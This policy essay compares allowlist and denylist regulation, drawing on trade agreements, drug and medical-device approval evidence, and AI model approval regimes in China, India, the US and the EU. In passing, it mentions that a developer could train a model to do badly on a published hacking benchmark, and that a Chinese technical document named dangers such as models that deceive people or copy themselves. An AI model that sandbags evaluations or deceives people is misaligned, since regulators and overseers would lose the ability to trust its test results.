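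The OECD's *The value of market access and national treatment commitments in services trade agreements* examined five service sectors from 2000 to 2014, using the GATS and 95 regional agreements. It measured how much room each country's commitments left it to add new barriers, and used a gravity model, which predicts trade from factors such as the two economies' sizes and the distance between them. Exports tended to be higher where governments had less room to add barriers, even if they had not removed any existing ones. Companies apparently value protection against future rule changes. A denylist with loose grounds for a ban would offer developers little of that protection.

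### The move toward negative lists

A 2012 WTO study counted 32 negative-list agreements and 29 positive-list ones. Negative-list agreements are now the majority. *Means of liberalization and beyond* (Zhang and Sasanabanchakul, 2022) surveyed 187 agreements and found that governments were increasingly willing to mix the two approaches. It concluded that either approach can produce very open markets if governments want them.

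The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which took effect in January 2022 among 15 countries in Asia and the Pacific, is a clear example of a planned switch from positive to negative lists. Australia, Japan and Korea preferred negative lists, while China and several Southeast Asian countries were used to positive ones. The agreement let each country choose, and seven chose a negative list for services. The other eight, including China, New Zealand and Vietnam, started with a positive list. They had to propose a negative one within three years and adopt it within six, except for Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which have up to 15 years.

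During the transition, a positive-list country can also mark sectors for future liberalization. In those sectors it can list only restrictions that already exist, and if it later loosens one, a ratchet prevents it from tightening that restriction again. The transition gives officials time to find out which restrictions their ministries enforce, which a country must know before it can safely promise to open everything else.

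China had already made a similar change at home. Its government used to approve foreign investments one by one, using a catalogue that sorted industries into encouraged, restricted and prohibited. In 2013 it tried a negative list in a new free-trade zone in Shanghai, where investors in industries outside the list generally only had to file a notice. The government extended this approach to the whole country in 2016, and the number of restrictions has fallen since.

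| Edition | Restrictions nationwide | Restrictions in free-trade zones |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No negative list | 190 |
| 2014 | No negative list | 139 |
| 2015 | No negative list | 122 |
| 2017 | 63 | 95 |
| 2018 | 48 | 45 |
| 2019 | 40 | 37 |
| 2020 | 33 | 30 |
| 2021 | 31 | 27 |
| 2024 | 29 | No new edition |

China opened less than the counts suggest. Of the 51 items removed from the Shanghai list in 2014, only 14 reflected real liberalization. Another 14 were removed because the same restrictions applied to Chinese companies, and 23 because officials had merged or reclassified entries. A short list can also contain very broad items. The 2024 edition still bars foreign investment in online news and most online publishing. A company whose industry is not on the list may still need other permits, such as the filing that China requires for many public AI services.

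A government could move from an AI allowlist to a denylist in the same gradual way. It could begin by approving models individually, learn which types cause trouble, and then stop requiring approval for the rest. RCEP's deadlines would be harder to copy, because AI regulators can't know in advance when their tests will be good enough.

### What trade promises could mean for a ban on foreign AI

No WTO panel appears to have ruled on a ban on a foreign AI model, but the Gambling ruling suggests how a complaint might go. If a country has opened the relevant computer services without limits, a ban on all foreign chatbots would look like a quota of zero. A ban on one named model is less clear, because other foreign companies could still supply the same service. An allowlist would not normally be a quota if any developer that met the standard could get approval, but it would be one if the government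 approved only a fixed number of models.

Zhang notes that the GATS rule against favoring one member's services over another's applies even to services that a country has not listed in its schedule of commitments. A ban aimed only at Chinese models could therefore break the rule even in a sector the country never agreed to open, unless an exception applied. Bans on government use are safer because the GATS exempts government purchases from its main obligations.

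NAFTA's successor, the USMCA, raises a different difficulty for allowlists. It bars governments from requiring a program's source code as a condition of sale, but lets regulators require the code for a specific investigation or examination. A denylist agency could fairly easily use that exception to investigate one suspicious product, but an allowlist that required source code from every applicant might not qualify. Whether the rule protects model weights is uncertain, since no programmer writes them.

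Governments can defend a ban as necessary to protect public morals or public order. The United States used this defense in the Gambling case. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws served such a purpose, but the United States had not shown that it applied them evenly, because another law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A government that banned a foreign model as too good at hacking would have the same problem if an equally capable domestic model stayed on sale. Test results for both models would be its best evidence of even treatment.

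The GATS also lets a country take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security. Unless the action concerns military supply or nuclear materials, the country must take it during a war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country may judge for itself whether its action qualifies. In 2019, a panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided, under a similar clause for goods, that it could check whether an emergency existed. Panels in 2022 applied that approach to US tariffs on steel and aluminum and rejected the American defense. The CPTPP and the USMCA have broader security clauses that do not require an emergency, so a ban would be easier to defend under them.

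Enforcement is also weak. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can usually block the ruling by appealing. Even a country that wins can only retaliate, as Antigua was allowed to, and a large economy may prefer to accept the retaliation and keep its ban.

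## Measured effects of prior approval on medicines and medical devices

Trade researchers cannot easily separate the effect of a list from the effect of the caution that led a government to choose it. Medicine offers better comparisons because the United States tightened its approval rules for drugs in 1962 and later relaxed its rules for some kinds of medical device but not others. However, most of the studies compare strict approval with milder approval, and only one of the rule changes came close to replacing an allowlist with a denylist.

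### The 1962 drug amendments

From 1938, a US company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell the drug if the agency did not reject it within 60 days. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress amended the law in 1962. Companies now also had to prove that a drug worked, submit their plans for human trials, and wait for the agency's approval before selling the drug. The amendments changed the default rule and raised the standard of proof at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

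Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not previously on the market) in the five years to 1961, but only 76 from 1967 to 1971. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many there would have been without the amendments. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from demand (measured, for example, by the number of prescriptions). He then compared the model's forecast for later years with the actual number and attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, Peltzman found that the amendments halved the number of new drugs and had a net cost of $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death.

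The FDA first replied that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Ratings from three groups of experts, which Peltzman had examined, suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. If that is right, the 1962 law did not mainly screen out ineffective drugs.

The method's main weakness is that it counts the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 as effects of regulation. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists several possible examples. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries, thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious, and companies might have adopted better but more expensive safety tests even without the regulation.

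Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. British companies had access to the same science and had lived through the same scandal, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. After allowing for the British trend, they estimated that the amendments had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

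The comparison with Britain is better evidence than Peltzman's forecast. It probably underestimates the effect of regulation, because it treats the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation even though Britain also tightened its rules somewhat in 1963. But the British data include only two years before the amendments, and the study did not measure how much harm the new rules prevented.

The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to rough figures used by Grabowski and colleagues. The burden of approval may also have favored large companies. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinationals.

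Mulligan (2021) pointed out in *Peltzman Revisited* that people who cannot get a drug before approval may turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, some of them unsafe or ineffective. AI users could similarly download an unapproved model while they wait for a safer one. The error-cost example did not count the harm from such substitutes.

### Longer reviews for the first device of its kind

US law puts medical devices into three classes:

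- **Class I** (low risk): the company generally only has to register its facility.
- **Class II** (moderate risk): the company usually files a "510(k)", which argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.
- **Class III** (high risk): the company generally needs premarket approval, based on clinical evidence.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost of the second route at $24 million and of the third at $75 million.

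*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device with the companies that followed. The first company's review took 7.2 months (34%) longer, which implies about 28 months, compared with 21 for later companies. Stern estimated that such a delay costs 7% or more of the total cost of bringing the device to market.

The extra time shrank when the FDA published objective guidelines for testing a given kind of device, and it had little to do with how novel the technology was. After the agency issued formal guidance for nine kinds of device, later applicants' approval times fell by about 40%, according to an article from the Smith School of Business. Reviewers seem to have been slow mainly because they had not decided what evidence to ask for, which also happens at the FCC with new radio technologies.

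Small firms made up only 6.9% to 17.2% of the pioneers in devices, compared with 36.4% to 54.5% in drugs, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. This is consistent with small firms being least able to withstand the wait, but they may avoid new kinds of device for other reasons. Every company in Stern's main comparison needed approval, so the study cannot show how many devices would have appeared without that requirement. For AI, the study suggests that publishing test methods early would remove part of an allowlist's burden without lowering the standard.

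The benefits of a longer review can also outweigh its drawbacks. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared medical devices in the United States with those in the European Union, which required less testing. It found signs that doctors and patients learned valuable information from the additional US tests. In the paper's economic model, the US requirements were indistinguishable from the level that would maximize total benefits to buyers and sellers, while Europe would have gained from more testing. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how buyers learn, but it is a serious counterweight to studies that count only new products.

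### Lighter review for established devices

Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device into a lower regulatory class. The study compared these device types with three groups that had not been reclassified at that point: those with similar earlier patenting or injury records, those that treat similar conditions, and those that the FDA reclassified later. Before the changes, the groups followed similar trends.

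| Outcome | Class III to II (12 device types) | Class II to I (56 device types) |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must do after the change | Show that its device is equivalent to an existing one | Register its facility |
| Patents | Up at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Up 600%, measured by FDA submissions | Up 72%, measured by patents |
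| Prices of related medical procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61–71%; deaths probably down |

The left-hand column compares a strict allowlist with a lenient one, because Class II devices still need clearance. Only the right-hand column shows something close to a switch to a denylist, because Class I devices can go on sale without review. Innovation responded much more in the left-hand column, which suggests that it depends more on how demanding a review is than on whether there is one. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two groups contain different devices.

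Rogers attributes the fall in injuries to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave makers of Class II devices considerable protection in court, which they lost when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large firms, which have more assets to lose, as Shavell's model would predict. In 2015, the FDA made the same change for another group of devices, whose makers had no such protection to lose, and safety did not change. The gain therefore seems to have come from greater liability rather than from ending review. A government with an AI allowlist could seek the same benefit by giving developers of approved models no immunity from lawsuits.

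There are good reasons not to apply the percentages directly to AI. The device types that the FDA chose to reclassify already looked relatively safe. The 600% rise is from one new firm per device type per decade to about seven. The estimates also changed between drafts. In the 2023 version, entry by new firms rose tenfold after a move from Class III to II and by 200% after a move from Class II to I. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review of the 510(k) process by a National Academies expert committee, could not determine from the data then available whether earlier exemptions had affected innovation.

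Rogers also estimated that when a device type moved to a lower class, serious problems became a smaller share of reported problems only if the type was at least about 30 years old for a move from Class III to II, or 63 years old for a move from Class II to I. These thresholds are rough, but a plausible reason for them is that manufacturers and regulators learn over time how a product fails. Frontier models are far younger than either threshold, and each generation can fail in new ways. The evidence for lighter review of mature devices therefore supports exempting simple, long-established kinds of AI much more than exempting frontier models.

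### The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices

The FDA already runs an allowlist for AI systems that count as medical devices, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans. Its public list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,553 (about 96%) had used the 510(k) route, 40 were new devices of low to moderate risk, and 21 had gone through premarket approval. About three quarters were for radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the agency authorized 331 devices in 2025 and that 502 of the 740 companies on the list had only one device.

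The FDA's published list is only a guide to the allowlist, because a company's permission comes from its individual authorization. Lenz (2025), in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, warns that the list may be incomplete because the agency compiles it by searching authorization summaries for certain terms. Some medical AI also needs no authorization. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk tools (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025), and in January 2026 it extended this policy to some software that recommends a treatment to doctors, according to the National Law Review. A hospital therefore cannot conclude that using a product is illegal because it is missing from the list.

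Clearing devices based on their similarity to ones already cleared lets the FDA handle hundreds of AI products a year, but it can also repeat an old mistake. If the FDA cleared one device on thin evidence, a second company can rely on that device to get its own cleared, and a third company can then rely on the second company's device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how gaps in evidence pass down such chains.

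### What recalls show about mistaken approvals

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 listed devices to the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. After adjusting for factors such as medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

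A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern, but with less certainty. Of the 903 devices it covered, 43 were recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one, but much of that gap disappeared after adjusting for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Whether the software was combined with hardware made a larger difference than whether the device had a clinical study.

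Recalls are a poor measure of false approvals. A company may recall a device for a minor fault that it quickly corrects, while a device that often misses tumors may never be recalled if nobody compares its results with what happened to the patients. The list of approved devices also can't show false rejections, because it leaves out devices that were never approved. To measure its error rates, an AI regulator would have to record refusals and withdrawn applications, and keep testing a sample of the models it had approved.

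### Updates that the regulator approves in advance

The FDA lets manufacturers update a device's software without a new review if the changes follow a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes in its application which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA clears this plan along with the device. For example, PathAI has a cleared plan that lets it add components to its pathology system, AISight Dx, once it has validated them, according to Citeline. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

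The FCC's rules on permissive changes apply the same categories to every radio, whereas a change plan is specific to one product. A change plan suits AI better in one respect, because the developer and the regulator can agree on the tests that matter for a particular model. Heron's developer might get permission in advance for monthly fine-tuning, as long as each new version refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the original. But a plan covers only changes the developer can foresee, so it would be little help if further training unexpectedly produced a new ability.

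### Devices with a stated use and models without one

A medical device comes with a stated use. If a company says that its software detects bleeding in brain scans, an evaluator can run it on scans with known diagnoses and count how often it is wrong. That error rate bears directly on whether to approve the product. A general-purpose AI model has no such stated use, and people keep finding new uses for it.

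The FDA has run into this difficulty with generative AI. No listed device used it as of September 2026, according to Mesko, although Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the government is letting some medical AI reach patients before its makers prove it is safe. In August the agency published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, the risks named in the paper include uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use and poor visibility into models made by other companies.

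The paper proposes evaluating the finished device rather than the general-purpose model inside it. A model's developer could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device makers to cite, but the file would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. By contrast, a radio module's approval carries over to the laptop that contains it.

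A government could apply this method to other sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling a power station. But a diagnostic assistant built on Heron could pass every clinical test even if Heron could also write attack software, just as Huawei's equipment passed its radio tests. Clearance by similarity would also work poorly for frontier models. Two programs that read the same kind of scan are easy to compare, but a frontier model needs scrutiny mainly for abilities that earlier models lacked.

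One FDA idea, a "competency assessment", comes closer to fitting general-purpose models. As the law firm Katten describes it, the assessment is loosely based on how physicians train, and a product would first take benchmark tests and then show its ability in clinical practice. Medical schools, like evaluators of general-purpose models, cannot test for every case that will come up in practice. The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for close monitoring afterwards. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), but formal rules may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance took years longer.

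## Governments that approve AI models before release

The FDA's allowlist covers AI products with a stated medical use. China also requires approval for general-purpose chatbots, and India briefly tried to do the same in 2024. In 2026, the United States began to review frontier models before release under a framework it describes as voluntary. The European Union lets companies release such models without prior approval.

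### What filing means in China

Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment before offering generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) to the public in China, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. They must also file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

In China, filing an AI model involves much more than the simple notice that foreign investors gave under the country's negative list, though both are called *beian*. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the AI system as pre-market approval, because regulators verify the submission and a company that fails to complete the process may be unable to launch. The paper compares it with Britain's register of government algorithms, where a department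 can still use a tool it hasn't registered.

The duty formally applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The regulations do not define these services, but Pi and colleagues found that in practice the duty covers all public-facing AI services, including those developed abroad. A company that uses a model only within its own business does not have to file.

A company that offers its own model needs the full filing. If its product only calls a model that someone else has filed, for example through an API, the company can complete a simpler registration with the local CAC office. This resembles the FCC's rule for products that contain an approved radio module, and it spares many small firms most of the work. Companies also have to file their algorithms in a separate register, so *Cybersecurity 2026*, by lawyers at Fangda Partners, describes a "dual filing" requirement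 (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

### The tests and documents

The full filing works roughly as follows:

1. The company tests its model and writes a security assessment.
2. It submits the assessment through the local office of the CAC. It adds its service agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used for testing.
3. Officials get access to the model and run their own tests. They may go back to the company several times, although Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage.
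4. The CAC issues a filing number and publishes a few details of the service.

Once the service is live, the company must display the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

Most of what outsiders know about the tests comes from the national standard that supports the filing process. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, explained the May 2024 draft. The draft listed 31 risks and put the strictest requirements on political content. Developers needed a bank of 2,000 test questions, updated every month, and the model had to refuse more than 95% of the questions it should not answer. Provincial officials often asked for higher scores. NetEase, a company that sells compliance services, recommended 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%.

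The draft did not require anyone to try to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer. It also dropped an earlier technical document's instruction that developers watch for more extreme dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. The earlier document set no tests for these dangers. A model could therefore satisfy the draft standard by avoiding political subjects and still be very good at writing attack software. The officials' own tests may cover more, but Bit Wise could not determine how closely those tests follow the standard.

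The final standard, which took effect in November 2025, adds detail on matters such as personal information and copyright in training data. According to a note accompanying *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by the Georgetown University research center CSET, the stricter measures may not be enforceable because Chinese companies release new models so fast. Pi and colleagues likewise doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. An anonymous tech worker cited by Bit Wise suggested that companies may train on forbidden data and conceal it.

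### How many services China approves, and how fast

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) judged that China had perhaps the most onerous AI rules on paper of China, the EU and the United States. Approvals in China have grown quickly. The CAC had 64 generative AI services on file at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

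By October 31, 2026, China's total had reached 1,245 completed filings, with another 955 applications on the lighter register, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), an announcement of recent filings. China completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. These announcements don't include the number of refused or abandoned filings, so nobody outside the government can estimate how often the system keeps out a harmless service.

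The average filing time in Beijing has fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). City officials attribute the reduction to one-on-one guidance for applicants. Filing may take longer in other provinces, but Beijing had 216 filed models in February 2026, more than a quarter of the national total of 796 that Digital Policy Alert gave for the end of that month.

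Two months is a long time for a model that competitors may overtake within a year. In the error-cost example, if each model stays useful for ten months, a two-month wait removes a fifth of the value of every approved safe model. The harm from a dangerous model would then have to exceed about 63 times the benefit of a safe one to justify the allowlist, compared with about 16 times if the review took no time.

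It is harder to tell how the system treats updates. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and the draft standard required them to repeat the whole assessment after an "important" update, without defining "important". The CAC's latest announcement lists 133 new filings but only one change to an existing filing, although more than 1,100 services were already on file. Developers surely changed more than one of those models in two months. Either the CAC does not announce most changes, or companies make most updates without a visible new review. If companies are updating without a new review, China's list covers services rather than specific versions, and much of what people use may differ from what officials tested.

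### Removing services that have not filed

A company that skips the process risks a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. App stores do some of the enforcement. According to Pi and colleagues, some have removed apps that did not comply, and now ask for an algorithm registration number before they list a new one. This makes an allowlist easier for a store to enforce than a denylist, because the store only has to check that an app has a valid number rather than work out whether its model matches one on a list of banned models.

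The checks do not catch everything. In July 2026 the CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). The CAC did not say how many had failed to file and how many had broken other rules, such as those on illegal content. But its two lists together had only about 2,200 entries even in October, so most of these products cannot have had their own entry, though some may not have needed one.

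### Small developers and foreign companies

Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations in China's algorithm register in November 2025. Tencent had 33 entries and ByteDance had 23, but 76% of the organizations had only one. Pi and colleagues conclude that most participants are small, which is plausible, although a large bank with one chatbot would also have a single entry. The register also leaves out small companies that gave up on registering, so it can't be used to count how many the process deterred.

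Local governments offset some of the burden. Shenzhen pays up to one million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each registered algorithm, and Beijing's guidance presumably helps inexperienced applicants most. The lighter registration also seems to work as intended. In September and October 2026, 224 applications used it, compared with 133 full filings. But the lighter registration makes small firms dependent on the companies whose models are already on file.

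Foreign companies have a harder time. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) explains that the CAC can have foreign services that break Chinese rules blocked in China. Apple released Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024. It obtained approval in China only in July 2026, reportedly with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba as partners, according to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026). *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration* (Li, 2026) also described a prolonged delay. Regulators may not have caused all of the delay, since Apple also had to find partners and adapt its software.

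The rules are less clear for a Chinese company that builds on a foreign open-weight model. The early technical document required providers to use only base models already on file. Some lawyers read this as a ban on models such as Meta's Llama, while others thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned the model enough. The 2024 draft of the national standard removed the clause.

### India's two-week permission rule

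India tried to create an allowlist through a government advisory. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a user that critics had called some of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist, and a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. On March 1, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling internet platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to label the models' output as possibly unreliable. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done.

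Founders and investors protested that this would cripple Indian start-ups. On March 4 the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the advisory applied to large platforms, not start-ups, although its text contained no such distinction. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that kept the labeling requirement but dropped the requirement to get permission.

The advisory failed mainly because the government had not set up what an allowlist needs. It had not defined "under-tested", which could describate almost any generative model, and it had no application form, deadline, test or reviewers. A company that wanted to comply could not have found out how, so in practice it could only withdraw its product or ignore the advisory. The legal basis was also weak. The ministry relied on rules about platforms' responsibility for unlawful content, and lawyers doubted that these rules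 allowed it to require permission for a whole class of software. China, by contrast, already had a portal and experienced officials when it extended filing to generative AI, because it had been registering recommendation algorithms for more than a year.

The episode did little harm because it was so short, but it showed that an improvised allowlist can favor large firms even when officials intend the opposite. This is because a start-up cannot easily judge whether it is safe to ignore an unclear order, while Google can ask the ministry.

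### The US order and the release of GPT-5.6

Executive Order 14409 gave US agencies 60 days to set up the voluntary review described earlier, including the classified benchmark of hacking ability used to determine which models are covered. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, and the developer gives the government up to 30 days of early access, the government and the developer jointly choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate, which addresses the risk that early access would go only to large organizations.

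The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does, so the public release could be delayed by much more than 30 days.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing. But section 5 preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export controls, and adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. So a company whose model the government restricted under another law could not rely on section 3(c) to get it back online. The Commerce Department used export controls when it acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June.

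OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day it had planned to offer the model to everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change of plan as "bad news". OpenAI told the government who the early partners were, and officials vetted the early users one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. On July 8, 12 days after the limited release began, Axios reported that the model had been cleared for a broad launch. All this happened before the agencies had finished the framework that was supposed to govern such reviews.

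By mid-July, the government's role had grown beyond this one model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarized a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners in their restricted-access programs. The White House said participation was voluntary.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by August 1 and showed it to selected companies at the White House on August 4. They did not publish it, so what is known comes from people who attended or heard about the meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop*:

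- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
- Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review, and no single agency runs it.
- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release.
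- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and employees have limited access.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the last point to mean that the developer's own staff could not freely use the model during the review. That would reduce the risk from models that a company uses internally before release, a risk that most proposals ignore. It would also make each review more disruptive for leading developers, since they use their newest models for their own programming and research.

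The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Officials told companies they were considering an expansion, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). As of early December, the White House does not appear to have published the framework.

Defenders of keeping the framework secret cite national security and the fact that the document is still changing. Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the rest, because a published test of hacking ability could teach attackers something, and a developer could train its model to do badly on it. Neither reason applies to deadlines, the definition of a covered model or the way to contest a decision. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, drew a similar distinction when speaking to Mitchell. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *The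 rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026).

Secrecy probably causes delay as well. Stern's study of medical devices found that reviews became faster once the FDA published what evidence it wanted. A developer that cannot read the rules has to learn them through meetings, which is far easier for companies with staff in Washington.

### Whether the United States now has a licensing system

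Critics with different politics call the arrangement licensing, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes describing a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, instead calls it a system of soft compliance. According to 高, she argues that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

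The opposing argument is that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out. A company could release a covered model without a review and still comply with the order, whereas doing so in China would be illegal. Most developers are also unaffected, because their models are too weak or have open weights. The evidence of pressure comes mainly from a few weeks in June and July, when the government had just learned how well the newest models could hack and had no settled procedure.

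One way to decide between these views is to look at what companies may do by default. In the United States, they may still release nearly all AI models without anyone assessing them. The same legal default applies to the few companies at the frontier of closed models, but the GPT-5.6 release suggests that they now wait if the government asks them to. Their incentives are therefore much like those under a licensing system, although the law doesn't require them to get a license. A company releasing a model against the government's wishes would be a much better test of these views.

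The companies are worse off in one respect than they would be under a formal license. The FCC and the FDA publish their standards, and an applicant can challenge a refusal, but a company that agrees to a request has no decision to appeal. The Center for American Progress also worries about favoritism. Officials who choose the early users in secret could give access to one political party and not to another, though the Center does not report that they have done so.

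Government review before release could help or hurt smaller and open-weight developers. Nolan found that they feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval, and some did not know whether they could submit a model at all. But they can release their models without waiting, which helps them catch up. When the delay is 12 days, as it was for GPT-5.6, apparent approval may well help a large company more than the delay hurts it. If reviews took months, the advantage would probably shift toward developers outside the framework.

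### The European Union's mixed design

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has different rules for different kinds of listed items. One part is a denylist of uses, which has applied since February 2025. It bans, for example, scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

For "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, the Act requires a conformity assessment before a system goes on sale. In most cases the provider carries this out itself, as with the FCC's supplier's declaration. An outside body must take part for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A major reason was that the technical standards providers needed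 to certify their systems against were not ready, a problem India had also created.

The EU's AI Act does not require prior approval for general-purpose models. Their developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so the EU combines a denylist for these models with duties to test and report.

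This design avoids a queue before release, and the computing threshold spares small developers the most expensive duties. The rules are public, although much of the documentation goes only to regulators. But a dangerous model can reach the public before any official has examined it.

The differences are easiest to see if we assume that Heron, the imagined model from earlier, is capable enough to fall under the strictest rules in each place.

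| What the company does | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers Heron to the public as a chatbot | Must complete a filing first | May release it, but the government may ask it to wait | May release it, with duties to notify, test and report |
| Lets another firm build a hiring tool on Heron | The other firm registers locally if the tool is open to the public | No federal review | The other firm must assess the tool before sale, from December 2027 |
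| Publishes Heron's weights | Filing applies to public services that use them | Outside the framework | May publish them, with the same duties as for the chatbot |

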